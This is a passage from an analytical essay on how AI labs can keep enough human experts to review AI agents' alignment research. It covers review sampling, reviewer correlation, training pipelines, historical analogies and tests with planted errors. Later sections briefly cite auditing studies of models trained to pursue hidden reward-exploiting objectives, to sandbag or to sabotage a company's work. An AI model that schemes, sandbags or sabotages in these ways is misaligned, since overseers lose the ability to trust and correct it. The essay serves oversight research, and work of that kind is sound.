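Finding no flaws in a sample isn't very reassuring either. If a reviewer with s = 0.5 reads 200 reports and finds nothing, the lab can be 95% confident only that the flaw rate is below about 3%, so around 150 of the 5,000 reports could still be flawed. With s = 0.8, more than 90 could still be flawed.

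The formula also assumes that a reviewer's success on one report is unrelated to their success on the next. This may be false, because agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all the flaws in a set of reports are of one kind, which the reviewer is equally likely to always spot or never spot. The average s is still 0.5, but the chance of finding a flaw in 200 reports falls from 63% to 43%, and it can't rise above 50% however many reports the reviewer reads.

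Sampling is worst at finding a single decisive flaw. Suppose exactly one of the 5,000 reports contains a mistake that would overturn the conclusion that a model is safe. A random sample of 200 would include that report 4% of the time, so even a perfect reviewer would find the mistake only 4% of the time. A reviewer with s = 0.5 would find it 2% of the time, and one with s = 0.8 would find it 3.2% of the time.

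### Choosing which reports to read

Experts should therefore spend most of their time on the reports that the safety argument depends on most. A lab can identify these by asking how much its estimate of the danger would change if a given report were wrong. The only experiment connecting a benchmark to behaviour in real use could matter far more than a routine test that repeats twenty others.

The benefit depends on how often the chosen reports include the decisive one. If the 200 chosen reports include it 80% of the time, a reviewer with s = 0.5 finds the mistake 40% of the time, twenty times as often as with a random sample. Any selection method that includes the decisive report more than 4% of the time is better than a random sample.

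But somebody has to make the choice. An agent could do it quickly, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that the lab would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most. People can reduce the problem by writing the argument themselves, listing every claim it needs, and only then asking agents which reports support each one. They can also read a random sample of the rejected reports, but this is a weak check. If 1% of the rejected reports were important, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time.

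Bowkis and colleagues propose another way to reduce the reading, called compactification. Periodically, an agent would produce a few new pieces of research designed to capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new papers alone, and the new papers would score higher the more accurate its predictions were. Human reviewers might be able to read all the new papers carefully. Nobody appears to have tried this on alignment research. It also seems to have a weakness, because the new papers would score higher for matching the original conclusions even when those were wrong.

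Neither approach works well if the safety argument depends on thousands of small results together. In that case, no short list of reports is decisive, and an expert who reads 200 reports carefully still can't say how much the whole collection proves.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each find half of all flaws and their results are independent, both miss a given flaw 25% of the time, so together they catch 75%. If their results have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

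(1 − s)² + ρs(1 − s)

If the correlation is 0, one reviewer's result does not help predict the other's, and if it is 1, they always find or miss the same flaws. At 0.6, the pair catches 60% of the flaws.

| Correlation | Caught if each finds 50% | Caught if each finds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer adds ten percentage points instead of 25. One reviewer who had improved from 50% to 60% would achieve the same result in half the reading time.

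Reviewers' results can correlate this strongly even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so that any reviewer finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that any reviewer finds only 10%. Each reviewer finds 50% overall. Two reviewers working separately catch 59% between them, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. Five catch only 70%, whereas five whose results were statistically independent would catch 97%. Adding more reviewers who find the same flaws hard soon helps very little.

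Two reviewers with opposite strengths would do much better. If one finds 90% of the first kind of flaw and 10% of the second, and the other does the reverse, together they catch 91% of each kind. This is a good reason to pair a statistician with someone who has trained many models, or an employee with an outsider. It also helps if the reviewers reach their first verdicts separately, though this won't make up for a gap in knowledge that both have.

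A lab that only wants to know whether its agents make mistakes at all does better to have experts read more reports once than fewer reports twice. Reading 200 random reports once each gives a 63% chance of finding a mistake, while two independent readings each of 100 random reports give a 53% chance. Second readings make more sense for the reports on which the safety argument depends.

### From percentages to people

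The practice schedule for ten reviewers assumed that each would check about 12 projects a quarter. A lab can use that rate to work out how many people it needs to review 5,000 reports, one of which contains a decisive mistake. The table still assumes an invented 80% chance that the 200 chosen reports include the one with the mistake. The ranges in the last row show the results for a correlation of 0.6 through full independence.

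| Plan | Reviewers needed | Mistake found if s = 0.5 | Mistake found if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 5,000 once | 417 | 50% | 80% |
| Read 200 at random | 17 | 2% | 3.2% |
| Read 200 chosen reports once | 17 | 40% | 64% |
| Read the same 200 twice | 34 | 48–60% | 69–77% |

In this example, 17 reviewers who find 80% of flaws do better than 34 who find 50%, which supports having a small, well-trained group. But even under the best feasible plan, reviewers miss the mistake almost a quarter of the time, so a lab shouldn't treat their approval as proof that a model is safe. The table also leaves out false alarms, which would take up more of the reviewers' time.

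### How many alignment researchers there are

There is no official count of the people who could do this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety research at about 600 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. The table totals the paper's listed guesses by field.

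| Main field | Researchers | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields or general | 190 | 15 |
| Interpretability (what happens inside models) | 122 | 10 |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and tend to do) | 100 | 3 |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 3 |
| AI security | 21 | 5 |
| AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) | 11 | 2 |
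| Other fields | 49 | 14 |

The list puts each organisation under only one heading, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers appear under interpretability, although some surely work on other things. The small fields are therefore probably larger than they look. Still, a lab that wanted two independent experts on AI control from outside its own staff would have few people to ask.

The researchers are also spread across many organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute has the most, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. OpenAI has 15 and Meta has five. More than half of the organisations have five or fewer. By this count, the three people OpenAI dismissed would have been a fifth of its technical safety researchers, though the company's teams have probably grown since.

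The total of 600 is probably too low. A reader commenting on the analysis noticed that the author had raised the estimates for earlier years since a previous count, and suggested that the current figure might need to go up by 50% to 100%, to between 900 and 1,200 people. The analysis also estimates that the workforce grows by 21% a year, which would bring the total from 600 to about 730 by 2026.

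A broader definition gives larger numbers. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public sources in 2026 and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, three times as many as in the other count. But Glass.ai included people who work on security or protect users' mental health, and fellows on temporary contracts. Many of them may never have run an alignment experiment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, and Anthropic added that safety work is spread across all its key teams.

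### Setting 600 people against 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once in August 2026. That is 50 agents for every technical safety researcher in the 2025 count. It is also 750 for each of Anthropic's own researchers by the narrow count, or about 250 by the broad one.

Most of those agents weren't doing alignment research. About 12% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI-driven research went to safety. If the agents were divided the same way, about 3,600 were working on safety, or between 30 and 90 for each of Anthropic's safety researchers. Computing power is a poor guide to the number of agents, so the true figure could be quite different.

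Several agents can also work on a single report. Chen and colleagues used five agents for up to 48 hours on each alignment failure. If 3,600 agents worked around the clock in teams of five, taking 48 hours per project, they would complete about 2,500 projects a week. At roughly one project per reviewer per week, the lab would need about 2,500 reviewers to check them all. This estimate is probably far too high, because many agents presumably do smaller jobs, such as fixing software that an ordinary test can check. Yet even a tenth as many reviewers, about 250, would be more than twice the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic.

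Other errors go the opposite way. The 30,000 agents ran on a single platform at one company, and other companies have their own agents. Researchers also spend much of their time on their own projects, so 600 researchers amount to far fewer than 600 full-time reviewers. Some are beginners, and nobody knows how many of the rest could find a serious flaw in work outside their specialism.

A more informative measure would compare the number of reports a safety assessment depends on with the number of people who can judge each one. AI companies could count both for their own models. According to Mint, the companies it asked have declined to say even how many safety staff they have.

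## Replacing experts when beginners' work is automated

Experts change jobs, retire or move into management, so a company will have fewer of them in five years unless newcomers replace them. Newcomers have usually learned by doing the simpler parts of research, which agents can now do faster and more cheaply.

### How many people must be in training

Suppose a lab has 30 experts who stay for five years on average. About six leave each year, so six newcomers a year have to finish their training. If training takes three years and nobody drops out, the lab needs 18 people in training at any time. If a third of trainees drop out, halfway through on average, the lab has to take on nine people a year and has 22 or 23 in training.

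| Average stay of an expert | Replacements needed a year | In training if it takes 3 years | In training if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 | 18 | 60 |
| 10 years | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 20 years | 1.5 | 4 or 5 | 15 |

Persuading experts to stay for ten years instead of five would reduce the number of training places needed by as much as halving the time it takes to train them.

A lab with 30 experts and nobody in training can't quickly replace the ones who leave. Roughly half the experts will have left by the time the first trainees finish. If six people a year qualify from then on, the lab will still have only about 25 experts five years later. The remaining experts also have to teach. If each trainee needs four hours of an expert's time each week, 18 trainees take up 6% of the working time of 30 experts, but 12% of the time of 15.

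### What nuclear weapons designers couldn't write down

Experts can pass on part of what they know in papers and code. Tacit knowledge is the part they can't fully put into words, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and people mostly learn it by working with someone who has it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which would be lost if design work stopped for long enough. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) describes their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

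By the 1980s, designers had computer models with up to a million lines of code, but they didn't trust the models to predict an explosion from physics alone. One interviewee said the models explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers therefore had to judge which parts of a model to believe and which imperfections in a weapon mattered. Each month, designers at the Livermore laboratory assessed 150 to 200 reports of nicks, scratches and similar defects for each weapon system.

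A new designer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". Younger designers learned by taking their simulation results to older colleagues who had seen designs tested.

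Designers lost such feedback when testing paused for three years from 1958. Older designers recalled that people came to believe their calculations, especially the younger staff once some of their seniors had left. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons, which cast doubt on many of those in service. Research reviewers who never see a conclusion overturned could become overconfident in the same way.

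MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the interviewees had reasons to exaggerate. Some were resisting a test ban that threatened their work, and they were used to compact weapons with little margin for error. Other countries' first tests also all seem to have succeeded, usually without much help from anyone who had built a bomb before. But those countries still had to work out a good deal for themselves. Even the Soviet programme, which had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, looked more like reinvention than copying. This history suggests that capable people can recover lost know-how from documents, but only slowly.

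### The loss of Fogbank

The W76, a warhead carried on American submarines, contains a secret material code-named Fogbank. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76s. According to government auditors quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the agency no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost everyone with expertise in production had retired or left. The Herald Scotland reports that the original plant had also been gone since the 1990s.

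GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) puts the cost of the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

People disagree about what went wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the report shows bad management rather than a lack of expertise, and an NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*) that the agency had not lost its crucial skills. NNSA certainly managed the project badly. The new plant opened about a year late, staff didn't use a pilot plant to test the process as planned, and the agency didn't start developing a substitute material until late. But GAO also reports that NNSA knew from the outset that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. Poor management therefore raised the cost of a risk that the missing knowledge had created.

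Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, explained the solution in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The original Fogbank had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and the modern process removed that impurity. The people who first made the material hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so fuller records might not have mentioned it. AI agents log far more of their work than those people did, but their logs can also omit details that no one knew were important.

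### Practice for designers who can't test

The United States has not carried out a full nuclear test since 1992. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, says that the designers still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would all fit in one bus, and that most of them could "retire tomorrow".

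The laboratories did train successors. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the designers, describes how they taught new scientists with simulations and experiments and tried to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s. He argues in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that powerful computers and new experimental facilities helped the laboratories recruit these scientists. Senior managers still told him that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement.

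Maintaining old weapons doesn't give people practice in designing new ones. Congress therefore set up the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in the defence act for 2016. The program is meant to exercise every skill needed to conceive, design and produce a nuclear weapon, and to pass direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. Designers can work on a design and build prototypes of parts even if the military hasn't ordered a new weapon. These exercises resemble the whole projects that a reviewer does without AI as part of a practice schedule. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the exercises work, because the designs are secret and nobody can test one by detonating it.

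The programme is a useful precedent for paying skilled people to do work whose product nobody needs. But the nuclear laboratories look after designs that change slowly, so what a designer learned in 1985 may still apply. An alignment researcher's experience with one training method may be of little use a year later, and few people in the field have ten years' experience to pass on. Alignment labs do have the advantage that they can still run experiments, so a trainee who makes a bad prediction about a small model can see it fail within a day.

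### A proof that few people had mastered

Pure mathematics offers an example in which the knowledge hardly goes out of date. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. Under the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

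The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to more than 10,000 pages, spread over several hundred articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. However, one long part, on quasithin groups, existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that part in 2004, in more than 1,000 pages. For about two decades, specialists knew which part still needed work, but other mathematicians could use the theorem without knowing about the gap.

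Few people understood the whole argument, and many of them were nearing retirement. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to rewrite it in one place, in a form younger mathematicians could learn from. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The series reached its tenth volume in 2023 and was still unfinished. By then a younger colleague, Inna Capdeboscq, had joined as an author.

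This case shows that publishing a result doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to check it later, and that the people who understand it may need decades to explain it well enough for others to learn. That long effort was still useful because a correct proof stays correct. A comparable guide to checking alignment research would probably be obsolete long before it was finished, so an alignment lab has to rely more on teaching people directly.

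Mathematicians may also need fewer experts in future. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished translating one part of the classification, the odd order theorem, into a form that a computer could check line by line. Alignment researchers can check some mathematical claims this way, but not a judgement about whether an experiment is informative about real danger.

### Why companies may hire fewer beginners

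Companies that need experienced reviewers can hire them from elsewhere, and Anthropic seems to be doing more of this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more highly experienced people than before "because the returns on intuition are much greater". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. The headline goes further than Clark's quoted words, which don't rule out hiring beginners.

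A company can replace experts by hiring them from other labs, but the field as a whole can't. If Anthropic hires an experienced alignment researcher from another lab, the total number of such researchers stays the same. The field is small enough for this to matter soon.

Beginners also seem to be having a harder time in the wider economy. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites five studies in which junior workers' employment held up less well in occupations more exposed to AI. One of the research teams, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Such comparisons can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes in those occupations, and they don't cover alignment research specifically. They also don't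 follow the affected workers, so they can't show how many found a similar job at a less prestigious firm.

A beginner can also have a job but lose the chance to practice. Yao cites Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which an expert at a console controls the whole operation and needs less help from trainees. The usual ways of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found other ways to learn. A junior researcher who watches a senior colleague direct twenty AI agents could be in a similar position.

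### How junior work pays for training

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, the economist Luis Rayo describes the traditional bargain, in which an expert trains a beginner who in return works for a while for less than their work is worth. His co-author Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that employers need some such arrangement because they are reluctant to pay for skills that are just as useful to a competitor, who can hire the trained employee away. Law firms covered the cost of training by charging clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by first-year lawyers. AI can now do much of that work.

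Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model when the bargain survives. In a later version of the paper, the result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a beginner who knows just enough to do better than AI. If this ratio is above e, or about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may disappear.

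A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained researcher produces X a year, and a trainee could leave at any time and earn as much as they can currently produce. The trainer therefore passes on knowledge gradually, so that it is always worth the trainee's while to stay until the end. If training lasts T years and people discount later income at a rate r, the most that a trainee can be able to produce after t years is

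x(t) = X exp(−r(T − t))

The trainer keeps this output during training. Its total value, discounted to the start, is TX exp(−rT), which is highest when T = 1/r. At that T, the trainee starts out producing X/e, about 37% of what a trained researcher produces.

If AI does worse than that, it doesn't affect the bargain. If AI does better, at a level a, beginners' work is worth paying for only once they are above a, and the training shrinks to ln(X/a)/r years. If r is one-third, for example, training lasts three years before AI. It falls to 2.1 years once AI produces half as much as a trained researcher, and to eight months at 80%.

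In this model, experts could teach everything they know at once, and training takes time only because the trainee has to pay for it. In reality, judgement about research takes time to learn, so an eight-month bargain would end before trainees were ready, unless somebody else paid for the rest of their training. But AI can also raise the value of a trained person, which makes the bargain more secure. If Clark is right that intuition has become more valuable, companies have more reason both to teach it and to hire people who already have it.

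Ide describes a problem that could arise even if companies hire as many beginners as ever. In his model, beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work with. When machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, and the others go to work for weaker experts. Output rises at first, but the next generation is less skilled.

Suppose an expert who finds 80% of flaws used to work with four juniors. With agents, the expert needs only two, and the other two work with someone who finds only 50%. If the juniors end up as good as their mentors, their average falls from 80% to 65%, even though all four stayed employed. Most juniors can't pay to stay with the better mentor, although they would earn more later, because they have no savings and can't borrow against a skill they don't yet have. They can only offer their labour, which automation has made less valuable.

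The effect can also go the other way. If agents save the best expert enough time to run twice as many projects with two juniors each, all four juniors can stay. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but calls it preliminary. His model is about the growth of whole economies and assumes that skill passes perfectly from mentor to junior, which is surely too simple. It still gives an alignment lab a reason to track which experts its juniors work with, as well as how many juniors it has.

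### Ways to keep training people

An apprenticeship in research review could work much as it did for weapons designers. The trainee and an expert would each write a verdict on the same project, then compare their verdicts. The trainee would also run some experiments without AI. Trainees should spend part of their time with the lab's best reviewers, even though the lab most wants those reviewers' time for other work. It would help to rotate trainees between two or three experts, because a trainee who works with only one may inherit that person's blind spots.

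Fellowships bring new people into the field. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, and Anthropic runs a paid fellowship. These programmes last months, which is long enough to show who has promise and teach someone to complete a first project. But a fellow would need a job afterwards to complete three years of training, and that job may not exist if companies mostly hire experienced people.

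Labs could also pay trainees to work on problems that AI has already solved. Trainees would get quick feedback because the answers are known, and their mistakes would not put a safety assessment at risk. The work would have no commercial value, so it would not pay for itself as contract review did. If each trainee earned $150,000 a year, an invented but plausible salary, 18 trainees would cost $2.7 million a year before computing and supervision. That is a small amount for a company that trains large AI models, but a lot for a small non-profit.

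Competitors could still hire away the graduates. If half left for other labs as soon as they qualified, a lab that needed six new experts a year would have to train 12 a year, with 36 people in training at any time. The public would still benefit from this training, since the graduates would be checking alignment research somewhere, which is a good reason for labs, governments or charities to share the cost.

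No published study seems to compare how well people trained in these different ways can find flaws in new research. Until one does, a lab would do well to combine them, using a fellowship to select people, solved problems to teach the basics and an apprenticeship on current work to teach judgement.

### Could AI train people faster?

AI may make training easier even as it removes the old way of funding it. A beginner can ask an AI tutor questions at any hour, get comments on every draft and try out more ideas in a month than earlier researchers could in a year. In some of the trials, learners who used AI this way did better on their own afterwards.

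Chess players have had computer training partners for decades. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. That gain would raise a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%. Lower-rated players gained most, and the ratings of players at world-champion level stayed flat. Yao also describes a call centre where staff who had been using an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

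Both results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The chess computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, and they could measure their improvement in tournaments without computers. The rules of chess also stay the same. By contrast, an alignment trainee can easily ask an agent for the whole answer, and may never find out whether their own judgement was right. A tutor based on the same model as the agents could also pass on the agents' blind spots.

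If AI tutoring halved the training time to 18 months, the lab in the first example would need nine people in training instead of 18. It would still need six new experts a year, and each would still need experience of research going wrong, which may take the longest to acquire. A lab that shortens its training should do so while it still has enough experienced reviewers to judge whether the new ones are any good.

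## Testing whether reviewers can still find errors

A lab can't tell how good its reviewers are from the share of projects they approve. Suppose 10% of the agents' projects are flawed, and a reviewer catches 80% of the flawed projects but also rejects 20% of the sound ones. That reviewer approves 74% of all projects. If they start catching only 60% of the flawed projects, they approve 76%. They would also approve 76% if their skill stayed the same but the agents improved until just under 7% of projects were flawed.

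Reviewers' opinions of their own skill aren't much better evidence, because a reviewer who misses a flaw usually never finds out. The pilots and hospital staff who said they had got worse may be right, but they couldn't say by how much. A lab needs to test reviewers on work with known errors, and the simplest way to create such work is to plant the errors deliberately.

### How to run a test

The lab should measure how well its reviewers find errors before it hands over much more of its research, because it can't measure a later loss without a baseline. Reviewers work without AI on studies they have never seen and write down each flaw they find and why it matters.

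To make a test study, someone takes a finished project whose result has held up when repeated and introduces one error. The report, code and logs must all reflect the error, or reviewers may notice the mismatch instead of the error itself. The lab should also record the type of each error to see which skills are fading. The invented examples below could all go into a study of sycophancy.

| Kind of error | What the tester does | What a good reviewer points out |
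|---|---|---|
| Unfair comparison | Gives the new method twice as much training data as its rival | The extra data could explain the improvement |
| Leaked test | Copies some test questions into the training data | The model may have memorised the answers |
| Selective reporting | Trains the model ten times and reports only the best score | The score may be luck |
| Overclaiming | Concludes from one sycophancy test that the model is honest | The test covered only one kind of dishonesty |

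Medical teachers have built something similar. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial with doctors in training, for which researchers put ten deliberate errors into each of five published papers. They chose papers several years old, which the trainees were unlikely to have read, but an alignment lab would have to use newer studies. The first and last papers were both randomised trials, which made it easier to compare a trainee's early and late reviews.

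Some of the studies should be sound, as in a review drill, and about half is reasonable. Real research often contains mistakes that nobody planted, so when a reviewer objects to a supposedly sound study, the scorers should check whether the reviewer is right before counting the objection as a false alarm.

Reviewers should get full credit only for naming the planted flaw, since a vague doubt could apply to any study. Scorers shouldn't know who wrote a review or whether it comes from the baseline or a later test. They should also record separately whether the reviewer noticed something odd and whether they explained it correctly, because the airline pilots with faulty instruments were better at noticing a problem than explaining it. AI systems can have the same trouble. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), AI agents received summaries describing a model's growing enthusiasm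 during a conversation and mistook it for sycophancy.

The lab then repeats the test with new studies, perhaps every six months. If the second set is harder, reviewers will seem to have got worse. Difficulty can vary a lot even among similar problems. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four groups of models with the same 14 hidden behaviours but by different methods, and their agents identified the behaviour in 51% of attempts on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest. To avoid mistaking harder studies for a decline in skill, the lab can divide the studies into two lists. Half the reviewers start with one list and half with the other, and they swap for the next test, as Trattner recommends.

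### What reviewers found in earlier tests

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to test their reviewers, with discouraging results. In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues reported inserting eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 responded. Half of the respondents found two errors or fewer, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

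A larger trial used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is at best about a third of the major errors. Reviewers also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing.

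These figures may understate how many errors the reviewers could find, because someone who has found one fatal error has little reason to list eight more. But that doesn't explain why reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with under 40% of those who didn't.

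The trial also tested whether a workshop or a self-taught course would help. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, both groups found significantly more major errors after training than untrained reviewers, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training peer reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Short courses are therefore a weak substitute for regular practice, though nobody has compared the two in alignment research.

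In Britain, people who read mammograms for breast screening regularly take sets of test cases with known outcomes, and can compare their results with those of other readers. Alignment research has no test this regular, but researchers have played "auditing games", in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team looks for it.

In the best-known game, in 2025, four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the teams found the objective. That is a good result for an open-ended search, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be from 19% to 99%.

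Such a game is also hard to repeat, because people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic used AI agents instead, which can start afresh each time. One agent won the same game in 13% of attempts, and a set-up that combined the findings of many agents won in 42%. Repeated attempts by agents are useful for comparing auditing tools, but they don't show whether human auditors are losing skill. The models in AuditBench could give people more games, though each person could play at most 14 before the behaviours began to repeat.

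Including sound models in these games matters as much as including sound studies in a review test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used three sound models and two flawed ones. The searching team at first flagged all three sound models and missed one of the flawed ones.

A blind test at Anthropic in January 2026 went better. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that were not saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to tell them apart with the help of an AI agent's reports. He classified all five correctly. The agent's overall summaries and average scores clearly pointed to only one saboteur. Bowman caught the other two by reading individual transcripts that the agent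 had rated as worrying.

This is useful evidence that an experienced person can still add something by reading the raw records. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test was fairly easy. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

### Has the reviewer lost skill or become more lenient?

A reviewer who finds fewer planted errors may have become worse at recognising them, or may have the same doubts as before but need to feel more certain before objecting. Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations.

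The theory assumes that each study gives the reviewer some amount of doubt. Flawed studies cause more doubt on average than sound ones, but the two overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt for flawed studies and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, shows where the reviewer has set the threshold. If H is the share of flawed studies that the reviewer objects to for the right reason, and F is the share of sound studies they object to, then

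d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling sound work from flawed work. When c is zero, the reviewer misses flaws as often as they raise false alarms, and a higher c means they approve more readily.

The table compares two ways a reviewer's hit rate could fall from 80% to 60%, starting from a false alarm rate of 20%. The last column assumes that 10% of projects are flawed.

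| Reviewer | Flaws found | False alarms | d′ | c | Projects approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At baseline | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 74% |
| More lenient | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 | 87% |
| Less skilled | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 58% |

The lenient reviewer can tell sound work from flawed work almost as well as before, so more practice at finding flaws would be the wrong remedy. The lab should find out why they approve more readily. They might have too much to read, feel pressure to keep projects moving, or think that the agents rarely make mistakes. Showing them the flaws they let through may be enough to change their mind. The less skilled reviewer does need practice, but would probably look like the strictest of the three if the lab checked only approval rates.

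The right threshold depends partly on how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm. If 10% of projects are flawed, the baseline threshold is best for a lab that considers a missed flaw nine times as bad as a false alarm. The lenient reviewer's threshold is best for a lab that considers it only about three and a half times as bad. If the agents get better, reviewers should raise their threshold somewhat, so a higher c isn't always a fault.

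This theory also shows why the *BMJ* trial couldn't settle whether training taught reviewers to recognise errors or just made them readier to complain. Training helped reviewers find more errors, but it also made them more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper contained errors, so the trial had no false-alarm rate that could distinguish the two explanations.

### How many planted errors it takes

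A small test can reliably detect only a large drop in the share of errors reviewers find. If that share falls from 80% to 60%, a lab needs about 80 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 50% would take about 40 per period, and a fall to 70% about 290.

One person can't easily supply that much data. A reviewer who checks 12 projects a quarter, three of them with a planted error, would take almost seven years to produce 80 results. A team of ten could do it in about eight months. The lab could also hold separate test days with shortened studies. If each of the ten reviewers read eight flawed and eight sound studies, at an hour apiece, the team would have its 80 results after 160 hours of work, or about 3% of its time in a quarter.

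The calculation assumes that each result is independent. If all ten people read the same eight flawed studies, the lab has still tested only eight flaws, and one unusually hard flaw can lower everyone's score. Trattner makes this point about fact-checking tests, where adding more people doesn't make up for having too few claims. Each reviewer should therefore get a partly different set of studies.

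Eighty errors are enough to show that a team is finding fewer flaws, but not necessarily why. If a team changed like the reviewer in the table, a lab using 80 flawed and 80 sound studies in each period could be confident that the team had become more lenient. But the estimated change in sensitivity (d′) would have a margin of error of about 0.7 either way, so the lab couldn't rule out that sensitivity had also dropped from 1.7 to about 1.0.

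Individual results are still useful as private feedback. A reviewer who finds six of eight errors in one test and four in the next may be just as skilled as before, but will probably want to know which errors they missed.

### Separating past use from present help

If a team gets worse at finding errors over a year, the test doesn't show that AI caused the decline. The methods may have changed, or two good people may have left. To investigate the cause, the lab can use two measures from Trattner, one for the effect of past AI use and one for the effect of having AI now.

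The first measure, the Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE), is the difference in later unaided scores between people who practised in different ways. The second is the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC), the immediate difference the tool makes:

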